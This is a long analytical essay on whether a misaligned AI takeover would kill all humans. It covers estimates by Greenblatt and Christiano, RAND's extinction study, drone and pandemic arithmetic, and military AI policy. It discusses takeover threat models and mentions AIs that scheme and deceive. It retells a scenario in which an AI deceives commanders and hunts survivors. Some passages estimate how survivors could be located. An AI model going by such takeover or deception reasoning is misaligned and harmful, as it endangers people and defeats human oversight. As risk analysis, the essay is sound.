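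People also need breathable air and tolerable temperatures, so the AI would have to limit its pollution and the heat from its industry. These limits could be a serious constraint at first, when the Earth was all it had. Christiano, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, therefore estimate how long they would delay the AI. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt estimates that keeping people physically alive would delay it by probably less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Preserving the Earth itself would take more, but he thinks probably still less than a billionth.

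The AI would lose very little by delaying its expansion, because it could go on expanding for billions of years. If the expansion of the universe carried a tenth of the reachable galaxies out of range every billion years, waiting a year would lose one part in ten billion. But this assumes a very patient AI. An AI that valued everything 5% less for each year it had to wait would lose about 0.4% of the total value by waiting a month.

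An AI competing with other AIs could lose even more from the delay. If its industry doubled every year, pausing for a month would put it about 6% behind a rival. If its industry doubled every week, a four-week pause would leave it with a sixteenth of its rival's capacity. Christiano considers this kind of conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares doubts that such conflicts would last long, because he expects one AI to gain a decisive lead. If several AIs did survive, they could agree to leave the Earth alone, but each would need a way to check that the others were complying.

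### Cheap for whom?

Yudkowsky's essay disputes the claim that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He compares the Earth's share of sunlight to $77 of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that doesn't mean he will. The essay argues that an AI with no wish to keep people alive would take their sunlight even for a slight gain.

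Readers objected to the example in *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, another posting of the essay. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) One noted that Arnault has given away around $100 million, about 0.1% of his wealth. Another suggested a different comparison, in which Arnault seizes a company that earns its founder $77 a year and makes it worth billions. The founder then asks to keep the $77 to avoid starving, and most people would expect Arnault to agree. A third reader answered that Arnault gives to causes he chose for his own reasons, and that an AI would have no particular reason to choose humans.

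Yudkowsky is right that an AI would not have a reason to spare people just because doing so would take few of its resources. His argument is narrower than many readers thought. As he says at the end, he is refuting the claim that the size of the solar system would protect people from an AI that doesn't care about them. But if sparing people takes few resources, a very weak motive could be enough to save them.

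### Would it care a little?

Christiano thinks such a motive is quite likely. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024) collects his exchange with Soares on the subject. He argues that humans would collectively use far more than a millionth of their resources to protect the wishes of weaker creatures, and that humans are the only minds of this kind anyone has observed. He sees no good reason to be confident that AIs would be a million times less kind. If an AI has a jumble of preferences, as humans do, the more it has, the more likely it is that one favours the people who already exist. Companies also train AIs to imitate humans and to seem kind.

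The table shows how much difference small amounts of concern could make. A trillionth of the Sun's output would run the shelters but not light the fields, while a billionth would cover all the sunlight the Earth receives. Similarly, Christiano accepts that at a trillionth an AI might store people's minds on computers instead of keeping their bodies alive, but he doesn't think anyone would have to die at a billionth. A commenter on a third posting of the sunlight essay argued instead that an AI willing to pay a dollar for someone's survival would still let them die if it had dismantled the Earth and their air and food had become expensive manufactured goods.

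Soares objects that an AI could care about weaker beings in many ways, most of which would not give people what they want. If humans could cheaply satisfy the wishes of fish, he says, he might prefer to spend the money turning the fish into creatures that understood friendship. Christiano replied that people trying to help usually try something else when they learn that the recipients regard the help as no better than murder. Soares said the exchange had made him think it more likely that a misaligned AI would keep existing people alive and warp them in some direction it preferred. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was less persuaded. He expects a superintelligence's idea of kindness to change as it reflects, perhaps until it cares about idealised minds that only loosely resemble humans.

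Yudkowsky and Soares return to the problem in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also part of the book's supplement, with examples they offer as illustrations, not predictions. An AI might grant every human wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction, or hold people forever to the values of the 2020s. It might decide that all animals count nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Several of these outcomes would be terrible, but people would be alive in them, so the examples are a stronger argument against expecting a good future than against expecting humanity to survive.

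Humanity's record with weaker species is mixed. Dozens of species of Partula snail died out, although nobody wanted them to and protecting them would have been cheap. Zoos saved several others by breeding them in captivity. Greenblatt acknowledges that people and organisations almost never get round to extremely small priorities, however cheap, but he thinks an AI managing a vast industrial expansion might do better.

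An AI would need to care much less about people to preserve the species than to keep everyone alive. A population of 40,000 is near the top of the published estimates of a minimum viable population. Keeping that many people in shelters, at 10 kilowatts each, would take 400 megawatts, about the output of one medium-sized power station. An AI might do this for research and still let nearly everyone else die.

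### What could people offer?

Being much weaker than an AI would not by itself make people useless to it, because AIs can talk to people. People sometimes dismiss bargaining with a superintelligence by saying that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, replied that humans would trade with ants if they could tell them what they wanted and promise to pay. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, and she estimates that they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for around $5 of sugar. They could also reach the insides of pipes and the outsides of skyscrapers.

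Grace concedes that ants can do things humans can't, whereas AIs may eventually be able to do everything people can. Her argument works best before then. Afterwards, as Soares puts it, an AI could rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner. Yudkowsky compares humans offering an AI their labour in exchange for sunlight to selling Bernard Arnault a cookie for $77 when he can buy one elsewhere for less.

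People would have only their cooperation left to offer. Even ants would gain from a deal in which they left the house and nobody poisoned them, and an AI might similarly find it easier to ask people to move than to fight them. Commenters on the sunlight essay disagreed about how much this cooperation would be worth. One doubted that killing people would ever be effortless, since they would resist. Another expected a superintelligence to have microscopic weapons that killed everyone before they noticed the attack, in which case it would gain almost nothing from peace. Nobody has built such weapons, but resistance would threaten an AI less once it had taken over.

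One commenter suggested that an AI might also spare its creators because killing them would make it look untrustworthy to any alien AIs it met later, while keeping them alive would take few resources and signal good faith. Another replied that those AIs might see humans as no more capable of negotiating than rocks, and so wouldn't hold the killing against the AI. Yudkowsky sometimes mentions the possibility that an AI would store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later.

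David Matolcsi proposes a more elaborate bargain in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). If humans ever build a superintelligence that shares their values, they could run many realistic simulations of worlds like the present one. Any simulated AI that took over but spared the people in its world would receive ten real planets. An AI that took over the real world could not be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations. If it puts the chance that it is in one at *p*, then by sparing people it gains an average of 10*p* planets and loses an average of 1 − *p*, because it gives up the real Earth only if its world is real. It should spare them if *p* is more than 1/11, or about 9%.

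Matolcsi wrote the essay partly so that a future AI would read it. *Message to Any Future AI* similarly tries to make an AI suspect that someone is testing its benevolence. Soares doubts that civilisations able to give up planets in this way would be common enough, or would choose to do so. Matolcsi answers that a few people could provide the planets from their own share. The arithmetic is sound, but the argument depends on the AI reasoning about simulations much as Matolcsi does, and committing itself to mercy before it becomes clever enough to tell whether its world is real. People cannot test either condition in advance.

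### How likely is extinction after a takeover?

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, the chance of human extinction would be about 25%, and about half of all people would die on average. Most of the extinction risk comes from industrial expansion. He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and an 80% chance that a small motive would be enough, which gives about a 68% chance that people are spared for this reason. After allowing for AIs that care a lot about people and AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He adds about 4% for AIs that actively want people dead or changed beyond recognition, and 5% for extinction caused by the takeover itself.

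One reader accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance that AIs would care even a little about people at no more than 10 to 15%. Greenblatt believes that AIs with all the power and no motive to spare people would end up killing everyone, so the reader's lower figure raises the estimated chance of extinction from 25% to at least 85%.

Other estimates are no firmer. Christiano gives about a 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions, though that need not mean extinction. A commenter on Soares's 2023 essay first estimated a 50% chance that AIs would kill more than 99% of people and a two-thirds chance that they would then kill the rest, which gives a 33% chance of extinction. The commenter later cut the 50% to about 20%. Nobody has observed an AI with this much power, so these estimates mostly reflect opinions about what such an AI would want. They can be used to find where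 people disagree, but not to settle who is right.

Greenblatt's figures also depend on whom he counts as dead. He excludes people who agree to have their minds copied onto computers, even if no human body survives, but includes people whose minds an AI drastically alters without their consent. If extinction is defined more strictly as the death of every living human, the first choice makes his estimate too low and the second makes it too high.

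Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative. He thinks people should act much the same whether the chance of extinction is 10% or 90%, because a takeover would be terrible either way. He also expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people while taking over, because it would be harder for them to win without mass killing. People can study that danger now by asking which weapons an AI could obtain and how many people those weapons could reach, even without knowing what a superintelligence would want.

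## What would it take for weapons to kill every human being?

Predation by an AI would mean deliberately killing people with weapons. Existing weapons could kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions. But extinction depends on what happens to the last few thousand survivors, and weapons built to destroy cities may be useless for finding small groups of people in forests.

### The arithmetic of survivors

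About 8.2 billion people are alive. Killing 99.99% of them would leave 820,000, roughly twice the population of Iceland. Leaving only a few thousand would mean killing about 99.9999%.

| Share of people killed | Survivors worldwide | Survivors in a city of ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million | 1 million |
| 99% | 82 million | 100,000 |
| 99.99% | 820,000 | 1,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 | 10 |
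| 99.999999% | 82 | Probably none |

Getting from 8.2 billion people to none takes about ten successive cuts of 90%, and a catastrophe that killed 99% of humanity would have made only two of them. If everyone had the same small chance *p* of surviving, independently of everyone else, the probability that nobody survived would be

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e⁻ᴺᵖ

where N is the number of people. For extinction to be as likely as not, *p* would have to be about one in 12 billion. If it were one in a million, about 8,200 people would live, and the chance of extinction would be practically zero.

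People on the same island or in the same valley tend to live or die together, and how survivors are grouped affects whether they can recover. If 8,200 survivors were spread evenly over all the land outside Antarctica, each would have about 16,000 square kilometres, an area larger than Northern Ireland, and many would never meet anyone else. The same 8,200 people on one fertile island would have families, crops and neighbours. A group of 5,000 that grew by 1% a year would reach a million after about 530 years. To cause extinction without killing everyone directly, an attacker would have to break up every group large enough to recover.

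### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

The most detailed attempt to work out whether AI could do this is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND published in May 2025. Vermeer described the project later that year in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They had expected people to be too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for that.

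The researchers did not estimate a probability, because they doubted that such forecasts help policymakers. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count societal collapse as success. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, and found that greenhouse gases much more potent than carbon dioxide posed the clearest challenge to their hypothesis.

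One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one in three areas would not prove it. The method is better at identifying the obstacles an attacker would face than at showing that nobody could overcome them.

### Nuclear weapons

The nine nuclear-armed countries have a little over 12,000 warheads, or one for every 11,000 square kilometres of land outside Antarctica. If each warhead devastated 100 square kilometres, together they would devastate less than 1% of that land. They could kill a large share of humanity, because so many people live in cities, but most villages would be far from any explosion.

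Fallout and cold would reach much further. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail for years. Vermeer's team concluded that even this would probably leave survivors who could rebuild the population. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland, and an AI that aimed them at the places with the most to burn would still produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. That comparison offers little reassurance, because a much milder event could still kill every human. Estimates of the death toll are more useful. Climate modellers disagree about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, but even a pessimistic estimate of more than five billion deaths after a war between the United States and Russia implies around three billion survivors.

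The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists three ways the RAND team thought AI might cause a nuclear strike. A government could give AI a role in launch decisions, an AI could deceive the people who make them, or it could break into the control systems. The team found no plausible way for any of these to end in human extinction. This finding is about how many people would survive a nuclear war, so it isn't evidence that AI couldn't start one.

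The conclusion also depends on the size of today's arsenals. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse agree that existing stockpiles are unlikely to cause a catastrophic nuclear winter. But they note that the destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s, and that a vastly larger industrial economy could build far larger arsenals. With a thousand times as many warheads, there would be one for every 11 square kilometres. However, a larger economy does not necessarily build more warheads. The world's stockpile has fallen from over 70,000 in the 1980s, while the economy has grown, because governments chose to reduce it.

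### Pandemics

A disease can spread to places that no attacker targeted. Vermeer calls an engineered pandemic a plausible extinction threat and thinks one could probably kill nearly everyone it infected. The RAND team was less certain. In a passage quoted by The Sociable, it could not determine whether a pandemic was a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out.

They mainly doubted that the disease would reach everyone, because communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger. Isolation worked in 1918, when the governor of American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine against influenza and nobody there died of it. In neighbouring Western Samoa, which had no effective quarantine, the disease killed about a fifth of the population. To cause extinction, an AI would have to attack isolated communities in some other way, and the team expected the infrastructure the AI ran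 on to have shut down by then.

Known epidemics have fallen far short of extinction. The worst case may be the Americas after Europeans arrived, where the Indigenous population fell by perhaps 90% over about a century, with war and forced labour adding to the deaths. A 90% loss is only the first row of the table above. An engineered disease could be much worse than any natural one, so history is weak evidence of how many people a disease could kill, but it does show that killing the first 90% of people is a very different problem from killing the last 0.0001%.

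General defences against airborne disease could make even the first stage much harder. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gives a rough calculation in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). Cleaner indoor air might cut transmission fourfold, tests that tell people within hours that they are infected might cut it threefold, and better immune defences might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18 (4 × 3 × 1.5). Someone with measles infects about 15 others if nobody is immune. An 18-fold reduction would lower that to about 0.8, so each round of infections would be smaller than the last and the outbreak would die out.

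These are guesses about future technology, and multiplying them assumes that nearly everyone has all three protections. Rich cities would probably get these protections first. That might save many lives but do little for the survival of the species, which would depend more on remote communities already protected by their distance. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend similar measures, along with stockpiles of protective equipment. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND's exercises on preparing governments for advanced AI produced proposals for better biological surveillance and early warning.

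Buterin argues that defences could be useful without saving everyone. An AI that already held a powerful position would risk losing it in an attack that partly failed, so a good chance of failure might deter it. This would work on an AI that had something to lose and was cautious enough to wait, but not on one that expected people to shut it down soon, or on a human group that wanted everyone dead.

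Buterin also says that his defences would work only if local authorities controlled their own security, if an AI could not hack all of them at once, and if the AI did not control public information so completely that nobody tried to defend themselves. He thinks people can still create these conditions, though they would be much harder to restore after a takeover.

### Combining methods

RAND's team thought a capable attacker might use several methods together, so that no single one had to kill nearly everyone. Two attacks that each killed 99.9% of people would leave one person in a million alive if they were independent, but they would not be, because the same people would tend to survive both. Someone in a remote mountain valley, for example, would be relatively safe from bombs, fallout and infection because of their isolation. The second attack would therefore kill a smaller share of the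 survivors than the first had killed of the whole population, unless the attacker aimed it specifically at them.

The team also pointed out that survivors would be more vulnerable to later disasters. A few thousand people with no medicine or stored food might not live through a volcanic winter that would barely threaten humanity today. The attack would then have caused extinction even though it did not kill the last people. But such disasters are rare, and a population that grew and spread for a few centuries before the next one would be much harder to wipe out.

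### What the attacker would need

The RAND team concluded that an AI would have to meet four conditions to exterminate humanity. It would have to aim for extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, and persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep operating without people, because the killing would have to continue after society collapsed. Still, Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps by accident, since developers are already building more autonomous AI and have seen it scheme and deceive.

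The first requirement, an objective of killing everyone, is convincing for weapons because an AI fighting a war would have little reason to search for the last fishing village after every army had surrendered. It is less convincing for the other routes, because an industry that ruined the atmosphere could kill everyone without anyone intending it. A person could also deliberately give the AI the objective.

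The biggest obstacle at present is probably that an AI would have to operate without people. *Why They Disagree* (2025) maps out the reasoning of one speaker who expects superintelligence to arrive before AI can sustain itself. If so, some people would outlive any AI that destroyed civilisation, unless it used a weapon that reached everyone without further help. The RAND team did not find such a weapon among nuclear weapons or pathogens.

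Meeting one of the four requirements can make others easier to meet, so it would be a mistake to multiply their probabilities as if they were independent. An AI that was very good at persuasion could talk people into giving it control of factories and weapons, and with enough factories it could build the robots it needed to manage without people. But Sienicki and Sienicki point out that evidence that an AI can start a disaster does not show that the disaster will spread, that attempts to stop it will fail or that nobody will recover, so each of these needs its own evidence.

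### Drones as hunters

An AI would need machines that could find, reach and kill any remaining isolated groups. Armed drones are the closest existing example, and the war in Ukraine has shown how quickly a country can produce them. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). By October, deliveries through the defence ministry's procurement agency were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025 (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*).

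Factories making 10 million drones a year would take 820 years to build one for every person alive. If output doubled every year, they would take less than ten years, and about three more to build ten drones per person. The number of drones needed would therefore not be enough to stop an AI that controlled a rapidly growing robot economy, but it rules out a global hunt with today's factories.

Most of these drones are built for short distances. RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* puts Ukraine's 2026 output of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, at 8 to 9 million. Because of these drones, Russian troops no longer attack in groups of 30 to 50. But the drones have had this effect along a front line, where soldiers know roughly where the enemy is and can bring batteries and spare parts close to the fighting.

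If each drone could search up to 10 kilometres from its base and return, a global hunt would need around half a million bases to cover all the land outside Antarctica, each with its own power supply and some way of making repairs. Aircraft that could search up to 1,000 kilometres away would need only about 50 bases, but they are larger, more expensive and much rarer. In August 2026 Ukraine was making about 300 long-range drones a day and planned to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). Most of these fly one way to a fixed target that someone has already located, such as a refinery.

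Tiny drones would need less material, but range would be a bigger problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a drone the size of a large beetle would take up about 16 cubic centimetres, so ten billion of them would fit inside one large aircraft hangar. They infer that someone might be able to build such a swarm quickly and in secret. But a swarm in a hangar is thousands of kilometres from most of its targets. A one-gram battery stores roughly a quarter of a watt-hour. A drone using two watts could fly on that for seven or eight minutes, covering a little over 2 kilometres at 5 metres a second. Larger vehicles would have to carry the swarm to every inhabited place on Earth, and a closed door or a strong wind might stop the drones when they arrived.

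Writers also disagree about whether drones favour the attacker. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a swarm currently costs much less to build and operate than to defend against. Buterin accepts that the measures against disease would not stop mosquito-sized killer drones, but he thinks the defences against drones are clearer and doubts that drones could bring a sudden, complete victory. Both views could be right at different stages. A city might be unable to afford protection for everyone, while a small group in a sealed shelter could hold out for some time.

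### Finding people who are hiding

If 10,000 aircraft each scanned 100 square kilometres an hour, they could cover all the land outside Antarctica in less than six days. Recognising people would be harder, because they may be indoors, underground or beneath thick forest. Suppose 8,000 people were left among a billion large animals, and a heat sensor misidentified only one animal in 100,000 as a person. The sensor would raise 10,000 false alarms, more than the number of people left. The AI would have to check each one, which would be a minor problem unless it was running short of working aircraft.

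Remoteness protects people from disease but may offer little protection from drones. Tristan da Cunha, in the South Atlantic, has about 240 inhabitants and lies more than 2,000 kilometres from its nearest inhabited neighbour. That distance would help keep out an infection, but the island's location is well known. People who left known settlements and hid would be harder to find, but fields, smoke and lights can all reveal a group, and foraging supports far fewer people than farming. Submarine crews and people in bunkers would be well hidden, but they would eventually run out of food. The survival of the species would depend mostly on people who could stay hidden, feed themselves and raise children, and there might not be many of them.

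Repeated searches could eventually find most of the people in hiding. Suppose there were 1,000 hidden groups and each sweep found 90% of those that remained. On average, three sweeps would leave one group, and a fourth would probably find it. But if ten groups lived where the sensors could not detect them, they would survive any number of identical sweeps. The AI would need better sensors or a different method, and the people in hiding would also be learning how to avoid being found. How long the AI could keep searching would therefore matter at least as much as how many weapons it had at the start.

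### What if the AI takes control first?

The main criticism of the RAND study comes from *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks. It objects that RAND looked for a way to kill everyone directly, when conquerors rarely need to do that to gain control. For example, the Netherlands surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 of its roughly 9 million people, or about 0.01%. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then cause extinction by any means and at any speed. The group also sees no reason why an advanced AI would restrict itself to the three methods that RAND examined.

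Some readers were unconvinced. One said that the critics had changed the question, because RAND had deliberately studied methods of extinction, and losing control does not make nuclear weapons any better at killing everyone. Others wanted a concrete example of another method. The author answered that whoever controls a population can make some people kill others, as happened in past genocides, and that an AI would have billions of years to finish the killing.

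The critics are right about the order of events. RAND's hypothetical AI has to hide its plans and fight a world that can still respond. After a takeover, it would no longer need to hide, it would already control the factories and weapons, and it could search for survivors for centuries. What happened later in the Netherlands supports this. Once the German occupiers controlled the country, they and their collaborators deported more than 100,000 Jews to be murdered, about three-quarters of the Jewish population. Thousands of others survived in hiding until Germany lost the war, but an AI with no enemies left could keep searching.

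Rotterdam is a weaker guide to how a takeover would happen. The Dutch commanders surrendered to prevent more bombing because they expected most people to live under the occupation. The government continued the war from London. People who believed that an AI meant to kill them all would gain nothing by surrendering. The AI would have to hide that intention until resistance was hopeless, so RAND's concealment requirement would still apply before the takeover. The AI would also have to subdue every country, including those with nuclear weapons, whereas the Netherlands was one small country next to a much stronger one.

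Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, argues in the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* (2026) that some extinction scenarios confuse intelligence with power. An AI trying to cover the planet in factories would need planning permission and would face lawsuits and protesters blocking bulldozers. These obstacles make a takeover harder and give people time to notice one, but they would offer no protection afterwards, when the AI could ignore the courts.

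A takeover could also kill many people without causing extinction. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that, if industrial expansion did not wipe humanity out, the takeover itself would kill about a quarter of people on average. Failed attempts could add to the toll, especially if there were many rogue AIs and one of them stood to gain from mass death. An AI might also kill people afterwards to secure its power. But it might limit the killing to keep human allies it still needed.

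*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in 2025, puts these steps in the order the critics describe. An AI gains control of governments and a worldwide robot economy, and only then uses biological weapons to kill most people and drones to hunt down survivors in bunkers and submarines. Buterin disputes that the ending would go so smoothly. In the scenario, humans give the AI its first army. American commanders put aside their discomfort about removing humans from military decisions because an AI has convinced them that China is building terrifying new weapons, and AIs in Beijing make the same case to the Chinese.

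## How much control over weapons have governments given to AI?

No government has announced anything like the AI-run army in *AI 2027*, but several armed forces use weapons that can finish an attack after losing contact with their operators. How much this adds to the risk of predation depends on the AI's role. It might advise commanders, steer a weapon to a target that a person picked, pick targets itself, or control the launch of weapons of mass destruction. Richards and colleagues were alarmed only by AI with autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction.

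Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, includes any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. By this definition, even a landmine is a crude autonomous weapon, because its victim sets it off. AI also lets a weapon search a wide area and recognise its targets.

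### What AI does on the battlefield

AI that only advises can still strongly influence who dies. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine +972 that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts checked every target.

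In Ukraine, AI mostly guides drones to targets that people have chosen. Jamming often cuts the radio link as a drone nears the ground, so the pilot marks a target on the screen and software flies the last few hundred metres. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At those rates, each hit takes one or two drones instead of five to ten.

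The same technique works far from the front. In June 2025 Ukraine launched drones from trucks against bombers at air bases deep inside Russia. Its security service said that AI helped some of the drones continue along their planned routes after they lost their signal. People had chosen the targets, but some of the bombers could carry nuclear weapons, so partly autonomous conventional weapons had damaged part of a nuclear arsenal.

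Weapons that choose their own targets also exist. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives on enemy radars when they switch on. UN investigators reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator, but did not establish that any had killed someone in that mode. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Ukraine is at war with Russia, and it is hard to tell from wreckage how often Russian troops let the drone choose its targets.

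The ICRC's 2026 paper describes autonomous weapons as already a reality. In August 2026, the heads of the UN and the ICRC warned that the world was "dangerously close" to the autonomous targeting of humans by machines, according to The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. These statements can both be true because a weapon that hunts radars or tanks is autonomous without being designed to recognise people. The UN and ICRC heads' joint statement also describes a race towards greater autonomy as "already well underway", as quoted in ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

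The United States is reorganising its armed forces around such weapons. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the American military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for a first working capability (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo, the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act. The command's mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned weapons. Human pilots control many unmanned weapons by radio, so the plan is better evidence of how many drones the Pentagon wants than of how much it will let them decide.

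It is harder to judge how much control China has given AI over its weapons. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, it displayed uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground robots, but a parade doesn't show how a weapon picks its targets.

### A supplier that refused

An AI company can also restrict how a government uses its AI. Anthropic, the American company that makes the language model Claude, let the Pentagon use Claude for military work but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human involvement, according to *The Claude War* in Open Magazine. The Pentagon demanded permission for every lawful use. A $200 million contract collapsed, and the government labelled Anthropic a security risk.

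The courts have since ruled partly for each side. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or forbid military contractors to do unrelated business with it, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026). Fortune's *Judge* (2026) noted that Anthropic had a separate, narrower case pending in the federal appeals court in Washington. In late September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic from military contracts, as Defense News reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

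The lawsuits were about how the government may treat a supplier, not about whether a machine may decide to kill someone. The Pentagon can buy from another company, so Anthropic's refusal will slow the delegation of weapons control to AI only if its competitors also refuse or lack an equally good product. The refusal would have little effect on the small image-recognition programs that steer drones, because many firms can make them.

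### Rules for conventional weapons

American policy permits autonomous weapons. The Pentagon must follow Directive 3000.09 but can rewrite it. The directive requires a special review of some systems and "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that this phrase has never had a clear definition.

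In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put the requirement into law and define it. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and shut it down, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The military would also have to log failures and near misses. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It makes a testing office responsible for checking that weapons work against adaptive enemies, though the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The draft is not binding unless Congress passes it and the president signs it.

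The laws of war require every country's armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants whatever weapon they use, but contain no specific rule about autonomy. Countries that want one have mostly worked through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers. Before its review conference in November 2026, a Peruvian ambassador proposed that negotiators complete a draft treaty on autonomous weapons by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, saw broad support for controls in a resolution that 163 countries voted for on 29 October. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement, although Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026)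 describes the 98 as supporting one or being open to negotiating it.

The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a treaty supporter's account of the final night. At about two in the morning on 21 November, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

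Experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting, and the parties will then decide whether the result will be binding. Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law was enough. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

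Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside this convention, as governments did for landmines in the 1990s. But the United States, Russia and China did not join the landmine treaty, so it does not bind them. A protocol to the convention would also leave out the weapons most relevant to the predation route, because the convention covers only conventional arms.

### Who decides on nuclear use?

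The United States, Britain and France declared in 2022 that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle for the United States and China in November 2024. Russia joined neither statement, and neither included inspections or penalties. Inspectors probably couldn't confirm that a launch system had no autonomous mode anyway, since a software update could add one.

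| Rule | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of war | All weapons, with no specific rule on autonomy | Binding on every country |
| Directive 3000.09 | Human judgement over American weapons | Binding on the Pentagon, which can change it |
| Mandate from the November 2026 conference | Drafting a text on autonomous conventional weapons | No restrictions on any weapon yet |
| 2022 and 2024 statements on nuclear use | Human control of the decision | Declarations |
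| American defence law passed in 2024 | AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in nuclear use | A statement of national policy in law |
| Senate committee's 2026 draft | No AI in decisions to launch or detonate nuclear weapons | Not binding unless it becomes law |

The Senate draft would not bar the use of AI to help choose nuclear targets, but a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. American commanders want to use AI for advice in the nuclear system. General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would help leaders make decisions but must never make them.

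Some states have gone further towards automatic retaliation, without modern AI. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which could send launch orders if an attack had destroyed the leadership. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to act before any missile flew. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. The law does not specify whether a machine would launch the strike or officers would do so under orders given in advance.

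### Language models as national leaders

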